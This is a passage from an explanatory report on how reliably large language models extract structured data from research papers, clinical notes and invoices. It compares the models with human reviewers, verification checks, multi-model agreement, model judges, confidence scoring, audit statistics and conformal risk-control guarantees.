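|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
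| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A background item, such as the criteria for admitting patients, counted as error-free if about 80% of the information was right, while the numbers for outcomes had to be correct. But the scoring can't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini left out 136 of the 208 outcome items in the first session. When Oami and colleagues told it to look for problems in its answer and improve it, its average rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, so it was capable of extracting many of the values. Across all three models, fabricated values were a small share of the errors.

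Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, found the same pattern in 58 trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone disease. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini usually returned correct values but missed many others. Prompts that named the outcomes needed for each review raised recall by up to 15%.

Omissions do more harm when they depend on the result. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme in which experts worked with AI systems. Accuracy was at least 98%, but completeness ranged from 85% to 98% and was lower for studies with many subgroups, densely packed data or non-significant findings. If a model tends to skip outcomes where a drug made no clear difference, a meta-analysis will overstate the drug's benefit even if every extracted number is correct.

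Tables of statistics often require a calculation too. If a paper reports that a test detected 80% of 50 cancers, there were 40 true positives and 10 false negatives. If the paper gives the 80% without the number of cancers, nobody can work out the counts. Kravchuk and colleagues' main prompt limited the systems to counts stated in the paper, which prevents wrong calculations but excludes values a careful person could work out.

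Other fields require judgement. To assess a trial's risk of bias, for example, a reviewer may have to decide whether doctors could have guessed which treatment the next patient would get, and the paper may describe the procedure without directly answering that question. Li and colleagues therefore recommend different levels of automation for different fields, with people making the decisions that depend on expert judgement.

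### Patient records

Hospital staff often extract data less carefully than people doing a systematic review. They enter it between other tasks, and usually no second person repeats the work.

*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on German notes about patients who had received radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The model filled in a schema of 61 fields and took about 16 seconds per note. Hospital staff had already entered the same information in a research database. For ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the staff's entries and corrected about 7.5% of them. The model matched the corrected data in 83.8% of fields.

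The staff therefore did better than the model on these patients, although the physicist started from entries that people had made, which may have helped them. The model's mismatches were of several kinds:

| Reference data | Model | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| a value | a different value | 8.6% |
| a value | "unknown" | 2.0% |
| "unknown" or blank | a value | 5.5% |

Some entries of the last kind may be facts that the staff had missed. Nachbar and colleagues looked into this for 24 patients in their development data. The database had no date for a baseline assessment of how well each patient managed everyday activities, but the model had supplied one. The assessment was in the notes of 23 of these patients, and the researchers credit the model with finding it. However, they list only 14 of the model's 24 dates as correct, so a hospital that accepted them all would have added ten wrong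 entries.

Dates were generally a weak point. The model matched the reference on the date of diagnosis for five of the ten test patients. Notes sometimes give only a month and a year, such as "08/22", but the database requires a full date, so whoever fills it in has to choose a day. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did slightly worse overall, at 80%. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

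In a New York study, people reviewed medical charts faster and more accurately with a model's help than alone. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed ten patients' charts by hand and ten with drafts by MedGemma 3, an open Google model. Each value in the drafts had a link to the passage the model had used. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the drafts, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

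The hand reviewers had little chance of reading everything. The median patient had 279 notes, and the median note was about 1,500 characters long, which together is roughly the length of a novel. The drafts helped most with facts scattered over several notes, because the model could process all the relevant notes, while a person with less than ten minutes has to search and skim.

MedGemma's own accuracy was 69.3%, but this isn't comparable with the 68% for hand reviewers or the 89% for reviewers and model combined, because the user study used a different selection of variables. The 69.3% is an average over twelve variables, and it counts three of them as zero because the model never returned a value for them. The average of the other nine is about 92%.

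The reference answers are uncertain as well. One clinician labelled each patient, and independent raters agreed with each other only 70% of the time. When they agreed, their answer matched the reference 81% of the time. The 21-point improvement is still good evidence that the drafts helped, but with four participants and uncertain reference answers, 89% is a rough estimate of how often the final entries were right.

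### Is matching people good enough?

Matching human accuracy is enough for some decisions. If a pharmacy's clerks make mistakes in 3% of fields and a model makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate, switching to the model leaves the average record no worse, and the clerks can use the saved time for checking. But "human accuracy" can mean the 68% scored by a junior doctor who had 279 notes and a few minutes, or the much better result of two people who work independently and then discuss their differences. A vendor can claim to match people by comparing its model with the weaker of these.

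The same average can also hide a very different risk. Suppose a hospital redesigns its letters and puts each patient's previous eGFR before the current one. Suppose also that any reader, human or model, has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the layout and then copies the old number every time. The pharmacy receives 10,000 of these letters and either divides them equally among ten clerks or gives them all to one model:

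| | Average number wrong | Chance that none are wrong | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clerks | 500 | 60% | about one in ten trillion |
| One model | 500 | 95% | 5% |

When ten clerks enter data from letters, somebody may notice that one of them enters different numbers from the rest. A model that reads every letter the same way produces no such disagreement, although once somebody finds a mistake, it is easier to work out which records need correcting. Real models are less consistent than that. Gemini 3 Pro got one of Kravchuk and colleagues' tables wrong in 13 of 20 runs and right in the other seven. But its errors were very unevenly spread, and it made none on 13 of the other 15 datasets.

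Having a person check the model's output reduces the risk, but only as far as that person keeps looking for errors. If the model gets a share m of the fields wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, then, ignoring any new mistakes by the reviewer:

remaining error rate = m × (1 − c)

With m at 10% and c at 80%, the remaining rate is 2%. If a better model brings m down to 3%, but the reviewer sees long runs of correct values, starts to trust them and catches only 20% of the errors, the remaining rate rises to 2.4%. These numbers are invented, and neither Gartlehner and colleagues nor Neuse and colleagues report a value for c. A team could measure c by putting known errors into the model's drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct, separately for wrong values and omissions. Omissions are probably harder to catch because there is no source passage to check.

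Human error rates in systematic reviews have been tolerable partly because a meta-analysis averages over many trials. A pharmacy relies on Mrs Hale's allergy field alone. If a clerk or a model leaves out her allergy, she could be given amoxicillin, even if the overall error rate is low enough to leave a review's conclusion unchanged.

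## Which automatic checks catch errors, and which errors pass them?

Human reviewers are slow and miss some errors, so many teams use software to reject impossible values and flag doubtful ones for human review. These checks use different information. A range rule uses only the value, an equation also uses other fields in the record, and a second model reads the document again. An error passes a check if it is consistent with the information that check uses.

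### Rules for types, ranges and arithmetic

The simplest rules check whether a value has the right form. In an example from Goh and Mueller, a model reads an invoice dated 12 February 2024 for $1,530.00 and extracts the date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. A rule that only requires digits in the right places accepts both values. A calendar rule rejects the date because February never has 31 days, but no rule about types or ranges can reject the amount.

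The faulty record of Mrs Hale's longer letter gives similar results:

| Error | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ramipril 500 mg instead of 5 mg | at most 10 mg a day | caught |
| amoxicillin 5 mg instead of 500 mg | at least 250 mg for an adult | caught |
| eGFR 25 instead of 52 | between 0 and 150 | passes |
| blood pressure left out | null is allowed | passes |
| allergies "none" instead of null | one of the listed options | passes |

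A rule that compares fields could catch the wrong eGFR. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from the patient's blood creatinine, age and sex, so if the letter also gives the creatinine, software can repeat the calculation and find that 25 doesn't fit. Software can't check an allergy this way because there is no formula for calculating one.

### A solar-cell database that combines several checks

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a working pipeline built around such rules. Perovskites are crystals that many laboratories use in experimental solar cells. The pipeline finds new papers and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to extract each cell's materials and performance. It has added 7,816 cells from 2,582 publications to an older, hand-made database.

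Constrained output keeps the field names and types valid, and software converts all units to a standard form. The software then searches the paper for each extracted number and deletes any it doesn't find. This search is looser than checking a quotation because it accepts an efficiency of 21.3% if the paper contains 21.3, 0.213 or a rounded 21%. A mention of 21% humidity could therefore let an invented efficiency through.

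The strongest check uses physics. A cell's efficiency, the share of the light's energy that it turns into electricity, follows from three other measurements under standard light:

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) / 100

The pipeline discards a cell if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Suppose a paper describes cell A (25 mA/cm², 1.10 V, 80%, efficiency 22.0%) and cell B (24 mA/cm², 1.15 V, 78%, efficiency 21.5%). The check would treat these records of cell A as follows:

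| Values entered for cell A | Calculated | Entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all from cell A | 22.0% | 22.0% | accepted, correct |
| voltage from cell B, the rest from A | 23.0% | 22.0% | discarded |
| all four from cell B | 21.5% | 21.5% | accepted, wrong |
| cell A's current and fill factor swapped | 22.0% | 22.0% | accepted, wrong |

A range rule could catch the swap in the last row, because no such cell produces 80 mA/cm² in ordinary sunlight. The error in the third row is harder to detect, because all four numbers belong together and appear in the paper.

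The equation holds for 99.6% of the entries the model extracted and 82.2% of those that people entered in the older database. This isn't a fair comparison of reading accuracy, because the pipeline discards model entries that fail, and many of the human entries are averages over several cells, which needn't satisfy the equation exactly. Shabih and colleagues traced nearly all the remaining failures among the model's entries to wrong information about the light used in the test.

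The equation covers fields that the model already extracted fairly well. In a test on 20 papers, Claude Sonnet 4's precision before any filtering was 95.8% for current density and 93.0% for fill factor, but 79.3% for the duration of processing steps, which no equation constrains.

The pipeline also rejects efficiencies of 27.5% or more to exclude more complex devices. It would reject a genuine record above that limit until someone changed the rule. Losing data on some solar cells does little harm to a study of trends in solar research, but a pharmacy can't delete an allergy entry just because it fails a check.

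### Running the same model again

Where no rule applies, software can repeat the extraction and look for differences. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models extract values from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein, five times each. The models got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs and 4.4% wrong in all five. The other 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others.

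Running a model repeatedly can expose values that change between runs, but if the model gives the same wrong value every time, repetition only adds false confidence. The models' average accuracy was about 89%, and 4.4% of values were always wrong, so those values account for roughly 40% of the errors in a typical run.

In a second task, the models decided whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. Romanov and colleagues compared the majority vote of each model's five runs with the answers on which two human reviewers agreed:

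| Vote | Majority matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2% |

A split vote is a useful warning, since a 3 to 2 majority on a yes-or-no question was right only slightly more often than chance. However, most votes were unanimous. The majority was wrong 10.8% of the time, and these figures imply that slightly more than half of these errors came from unanimous votes, so a team that reviewed every split vote would still miss them.

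Repeating an extraction may work better as a check on fields that the source leaves blank. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) cites a study in which repeated extractions matched 94.1% of the time when the paper gave the value and 77.2% of the time when it didn't.

### Running a second model

Five different models voting matched Romanov and colleagues' reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. A second model helps because it makes some different mistakes, but it helps less when the two share more mistakes.

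As with two documents, if two models each get 5% of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of fields. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the fields the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 2% of fields, eight times as many.

Being wrong on the same field isn't the same as giving the same wrong value. If one model enters an eGFR of 68 and the other 25, software sees a disagreement and can send the field to a person. If both enter 68, it accepts the error. Suppose that two models that are both wrong give the same value 60% of the time. For 10,000 fields, the results would be:

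| | Independent errors | Errors shared in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,200 |
| Sent to a person | 960 | 680 |
| Wrong but accepted | 15 | 120 |

Models that make the same errors disagree less often, so they look more reliable and create less work for reviewers, but they let through eight times as many errors. High agreement between two models is therefore not enough reason to trust them.

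Agreement rates can also include fields that both models leave blank. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports a closeness score of 88.76% between Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on materials research, and its scoring counts a blank in both outputs as agreement. If 70 of 100 fields were blank in both and the models matched on 20 of the other 30, they would agree on 90% of all fields but differ on a third of the fields that at least one model filled in. Some shared blanks can also be errors, because both models can miss a value that is in the document.

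### Evidence from pairs of models

In an early test in 2024, Gong and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They report that accuracy was 94% on the 342 of 391 test answers where the models agreed, and that the hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. On the other 49 answers, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

About 40% of GPT-4-turbo's errors were therefore in answers on which the two models agreed. Almost all of these shared errors were omissions, since precision on these answers was 100% and recall was 92%. When each model was given the other's response and could revise its own, 25 of the 49 disagreements became agreements, but only 76% of those new agreements were correct, so this step can hide errors that the disagreement would have flagged.

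Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. With 48 fields per paper, there were 384 fields:

| | Gemini correct | Gemini partly correct | Gemini incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT correct | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partly correct | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 |

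GPT-5.2 got 25 of the 384 fields wrong, and Gemini got 21 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong on 15. Those 15 fields make up 60% of GPT-5.2's errors and 71% of Gemini's. The partly correct answers, which mostly lacked a detail such as a range, overlapped even more.

Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%). Their table gives 339 (88.3%), which is the sum of the first row and first column. Even the correct figure is weak evidence of how well an automatic check would work, because software can't determine which answer is right when two differ.

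The study doesn't report for how many of the 15 shared errors both models gave the same wrong value. If they did for all 15, comparing their answers would reveal only 10 of GPT's 25 errors. Many errors in the surgical fields came from assigning a technique to the wrong operation, and two models could easily make that mistake in the same way. With only eight papers, the percentages are uncertain, but 15 shared errors are very unlikely to be due to chance.

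Some errors that models share may be mistakes in the reference answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) argues this after comparing GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human extractions from 536 papers. Romanov and colleagues found several errors in an expert dataset because nearly all their models disagreed with it. But the disease-model study acknowledges that two models may agree because they had the same training data or prompt, or because the same PDF software garbled the text for both.

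### How often different companies' models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

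Models give the same wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

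They also found a possible way to choose a second model. They compressed different models' answers to open-ended questions together, as a zip program would, and measured the space saved, which is greater when the answers share text patterns. On a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs most similar by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the answers' meaning was much less useful, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Choosing a model that writes differently might therefore reduce shared errors, but nobody seems to have tested this on extraction.

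Two models that misread the same sentence in a letter will often choose the same wrong value, because the letter contains only a few plausible ones, such as the patient's previous result. This can happen even with a field such as eGFR, which has far more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question.

### Models as judges

A model judge checks the values in the finished record against the document. This generates less text than a second extraction, but the judge starts from an answer that may look reasonable even when it is wrong.

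*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers deliberately put errors into a table about ten sources. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 wrong cells created by swapping the contents of two columns and then two rows, and it cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. It identified one of four random pieces of text as unrelated to its source.

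Goh and Mueller attribute such failures partly to how much a judge has to check at once. They found that a judge scoring a whole record tends to overlook errors in some fields, and that a judge performs worse when it scores every field in a single call than when it scores each field in a separate call. Separate calls are slow and expensive for large schemas. Their method makes five calls in parallel with different instructions, some about the whole record and some about its fields, and combines the scores.

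Part of the combination uses a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. If 19 fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.905, but the harmonic mean is 0.5. This helps when one bad field can do serious harm, but only if the judge scores that field low.

A judge also tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies to grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same one. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges are also poor at detecting omissions, as the tests on clinical notes showed, so a team should separately measure how well a judge detects missing values.

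### How well confidence scores rank errors

Many systems give each field a confidence score rather than a yes or no, and send the lowest-scoring fields to a person. The score can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, or the model can generate a confidence rating as part of its output.

A common measure of such scores is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and random scores have 0.5. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, compared several methods on 267 invoice fields, of which GPT-4o had got 26.6% wrong:

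| Score | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier using text-recognition data | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Same classifier, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

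According to Kumar, the simple scores are weak because they measure confidence in the output, while many errors come from the document. If text-recognition software misreads a blurred number, a model can copy the wrong digits with near certainty. This is plausible, since data about the text recognition alone gave an AUC of 0.896. But a trained classifier got 0.880 from token probabilities and related statistics, so these contain much more information about errors than their average does.

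The full system also reads each invoice in two ways. One prompt asks for each field in the schema, which encourages the model to invent missing values. The other asks what the document contains, which makes the model more likely to miss inconspicuous values. If only the first reading returns an allergy for Mrs Hale, that field is worth checking. Adding the second reading raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, so an independent test on other documents would be useful.

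*Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) tested scores for detecting errors in the output of five models across four datasets. Cleanlab's product ranked first. For individual fields, calling a judge model separately for each field ranked second, and calling it once for all fields ranked third. Token probabilities gave inconsistent results on whole records and were unavailable for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

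The researchers report a 25% advantage for the product, but they work for the company that sells it and also prepared the datasets. All the judges ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, so the ranking might change with a stronger judge.

They also write that teams can review just the 1–5% of cases where a model is untrustworthy. That works only if errors are about that rare and nearly all of them get the lowest scores. In Kumar's test, 26.6% of the fields were wrong, so a team that reviewed only 5% of all fields would have missed most of the errors.

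### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

A score can rank fields well without being a reliable probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the fields that score 0.9 are correct. Halving a set of calibrated scores would make them too low but leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged. To measure calibration error, researchers usually group fields with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct values, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's size.

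In Kumar's test, the full classifier ranked errors far better than repeated runs did, but its calibration was worse. Mapping its scores to the accuracy observed on separate examples reduced the calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034 and barely affected the ranking. This mapping needs correct answers for documents like those the system will process. When Kumar moved the classifier from invoices to shop receipts without retraining, the AUC fell to 0.858, and he used labelled receipts to recalibrate the scores.

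A team then has to choose the score above which software accepts a field without review. Here is an invented example with 1,000 fields, 50 of them wrong:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 30 | 3.2% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

Reviewers find 20 errors in the first 50 reviews but only seven in the last 300. The five remaining errors have very high scores, so raising the threshold further would mostly send reviewers correct values. That extra work may still be worthwhile for an allergy field, but a pharmacy could accept a higher risk of error in the referring hospital's name.

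A threshold also has to suit the score. In Kumar's test, a threshold of 0.5 on either the average log-probability or the stated confidence accepted every correct field and almost all the wrong ones. Of the fields his full classifier scored highest, 99.1% were correct. Since the test set contained only about 196 correct fields, this must mean one error in roughly 111 fields, and a second error would have nearly doubled the error rate.

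## Can the remaining error rate be bounded?

An error rate measured on a random sample can be used to set an upper limit on the true rate if later documents resemble the sampled ones. The limit can be much higher than the measured rate. Kumar's classifier had one error among the roughly 111 fields it scored highest, or 0.9%. If the true rate were 4.2%, a sample of that size would still have one error or none one time in twenty.

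### What an audit can support

Suppose the pharmacy draws n fields at random from last month's records, compares each one with its letter and finds k errors. The exact upper limit, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate p at which k errors or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Over many audits, this limit falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. If the audit finds no errors, only one term of the sum remains:

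(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. An audit of 300 fields without an error therefore supports a limit of 1%. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy needs 29,956 fields without an error, and more if it finds any:

| Errors found | Upper limit | Fields needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
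| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Checking 30,000 fields at 20 seconds each takes 167 hours. The model's true error rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of finding no errors in those fields is 22%, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The pharmacy has to fix the size of the audit in advance. If it keeps adding fields until the limit looks good enough, it will understate the error rate more than 5% of the time.

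### From fields to records

If each of the 20 fields in a record has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

If errors aren't independent, the chance that a record contains at least one error can be as low as 1%, when all 20 fields always fail together. It can't exceed 20%, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the fields' error rates. This limit also holds when fields have different error rates, and the sum needs to include only the fields that a decision uses. If the pharmacy's software reads three fields before it releases a drug, their error rates might add up to 3% even though 18% of complete records contain an error.

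Clustering also makes an audit less informative than its size suggests. A bad scan can spoil many fields in one letter, so 20 fields from one letter usually tell the pharmacy less than one field from each of 20 letters. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of checked fields per letter, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same letter. It is 0 if fields go wrong independently and 1 if all the fields in a letter are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of checked fields by the design effect gives the effective sample size. An audit of 30,000 fields from 1,500 letters, with no errors, would support these limits:

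| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 15,385 | about 1 in 5,100 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 6,250 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |

This correction is approximate, and an audit that finds no errors can't be used to estimate ρ. Checking one field from each of 30,000 letters is safer, but the reviewer then has to open every letter. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, estimated design effects between 1.84 and 2.45 on receipts and forms, enough to roughly halve the effective sample size.

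### Conformal prediction

An audit measures the error rate of a system as it stands. With conformal prediction, a team instead chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method uses labelled examples to work out how many candidate values the system must return to meet it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which for the pharmacy would be:

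1. Collect n letters with known correct values that nobody used to build the system. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each letter a score that is high when the system did badly, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the correct value.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new letter, return every candidate value whose score is at most q.

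Suppose the pharmacy has nine calibration letters and accepts an error rate of 20%. The system gave the correct eGFR these probabilities: 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The software will therefore return every value with a probability of at least 0.40.

Suppose that, for Mrs Hale's letter, the system assigns probabilities of 0.55 to 52, 0.42 to 68 and 0.03 to 25. The software returns the set {52, 68}, and a person has to choose between them. If 52 had a probability of 0.93, the software would return only 52.

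The proof assumes that the nine calibration letters and the new letter are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. If there are no ties, the new letter's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct value. This holds however bad the model is, because the proof uses only the ranks, but a bad model produces larger sets.

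Nine letters make a very unreliable calibration set, though. The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine letters the pharmacy might have collected, and its own set has a 7% chance of yielding correct values less than 60% of the time. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the actual share is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

Strict targets need large calibration sets. If the position in step 3 is greater than n, no score qualifies and the software has to return every possible value. With α at 1 in 10,000, this happens whenever there are fewer than 9,999 calibration cases.

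### Choosing when to abstain

Most databases need one value per field, so a set of two isn't much use. Conformal risk control is a related method that can set the threshold below which software abstains and sends a field to a person. The team picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(wrong values accepted in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the new field as if it were an error. Here is an invented example with 99 calibration fields and a target of 5%:

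| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Formula | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 12 | 13% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 7 | 8% | 8.2% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 4 | 5% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 3 | 4% | 7.5% |

The method sets the threshold at 0.8 and guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all new fields will be both accepted and wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply to the error rate among accepted fields, which is already above 5% here. That rate rises at the strictest threshold because the software rejects 30 more fields, but only one of them is wrong. The proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, so it doesn't cover this rate.

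Since the pharmacy acts on accepted fields, it probably cares more about their error rate. Learn Then Test, another method, can limit that rate with a chosen level of confidence. In one version, the software starts with a strict threshold and uses a binomial test to check whether the calibration errors rule out a rate above the target. If they do, it tries the next lower threshold, stopping at the first failure. The chance of ending up with a threshold that is too low is at most 5%, because the first such threshold it tests has at most a 5% chance of passing.

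Bounding the remaining error rate requires more data. At a threshold of 0.8, four errors among 70 accepted fields give an upper limit of 12.6%, so this calibration set can't support even a 10% limit.

### What the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new cases of the same kind. If the pharmacy repeatedly drew a new calibration set and one new letter, the returned set of values would miss the correct one at most a fraction α of the time. Learn Then Test offers a somewhat stronger guarantee, that the error rate among accepted fields will be within the target for at least 95% of calibration sets.

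Neither guarantee covers the eGFR in Mrs Hale's record. Her value may be one of the errors that the target permits, and those errors may be concentrated among patients like her. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that meets a 90% target exactly because it is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. They note that a guarantee for every possible input is impossible in the general case.

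### How many fields the methods accept

Three studies from 2026 tested such thresholds on extraction with a target error rate of 10%. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used invoices and advertising order forms. It combined two models with a score based on legibility, page layout and consistency checks. Gurram, of the company Zasti AI, used shop receipts. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim had two models extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports.

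| Study | Material | Accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | real invoices | 49.4% | reported as within target |
| Jin and colleagues | synthetic invoices | 72.3% | reported as within target |
| Jin and colleagues | order forms | 70.8% | reported as within target |
| Gurram | receipts, Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| Shrestha and Kim | X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 | 40.7% | 12.4% |
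| Shrestha and Kim | X-ray reports, Llama-4-Maverick | 80.4% | 13.0% |

Shrestha and Kim claim to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, but their own precision figures imply that both models exceeded that limit. Their rule picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate on the calibration data is at most 10%, without adding the extra 1 or any other allowance for chance, which probably explains part of the excess.

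With a target error rate of 5%, Jin and colleagues accepted 28.1% of the fields on real invoices, and Shrestha and Kim's method rejected every finding in the X-ray reports. All of these targets are hundreds of times looser than an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

A simple calculation shows why so many fields go to a person. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for how often any such method has to abstain. Write μ for the error rate before anything is rejected and p for the share of fields accepted. At most αp of all fields are then accepted errors, and at most 1 − p are rejected errors. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives:

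share rejected ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In Jin and colleagues' synthetic invoices, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, got 63.9% of the fields right. If at most 10% of accepted fields may be wrong, no confidence score could allow more than 71.0% of all fields to be accepted, and the researchers' score for this model allowed 70.5%. Accepting many more fields would therefore require better extraction rather than better confidence scores. At least 9.4% of the accepted fields were wrong, because 70.5% of all fields were accepted and only 63.9% were right. The error rate was close to the 10% target, without the safety margin that a high-confidence test normally leaves.

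Kotte, an independent researcher, tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, with targets of 20% or lower. Depending on the statistical bound, 51, 72 or 80 combinations passed, and none of them exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. On most of the datasets, the models were wrong too often to pass. Their average error on the three datasets for finding names in text ranged from 36% to 54%.

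### The cost of a stronger guarantee

Gurram's study offers the clearest view of what each guarantee costs. He had 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, 49.0% of them correct. He divided the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times, always with a target of 10%:

| Guarantee | Accepted | Error among accepted | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| with 90% confidence, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
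| with 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
| with 90% confidence, treating receipts as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The average guarantee held, but the error rate was above 10% in nearly half of the splits. A company calibrates its system only once or occasionally, so it might well end up with one of those splits. Part of the drop in the acceptance rate from 31.8% to 17.1% comes from using a simpler confidence score. With that score, the acceptance rate under the average guarantee was 21.2%.

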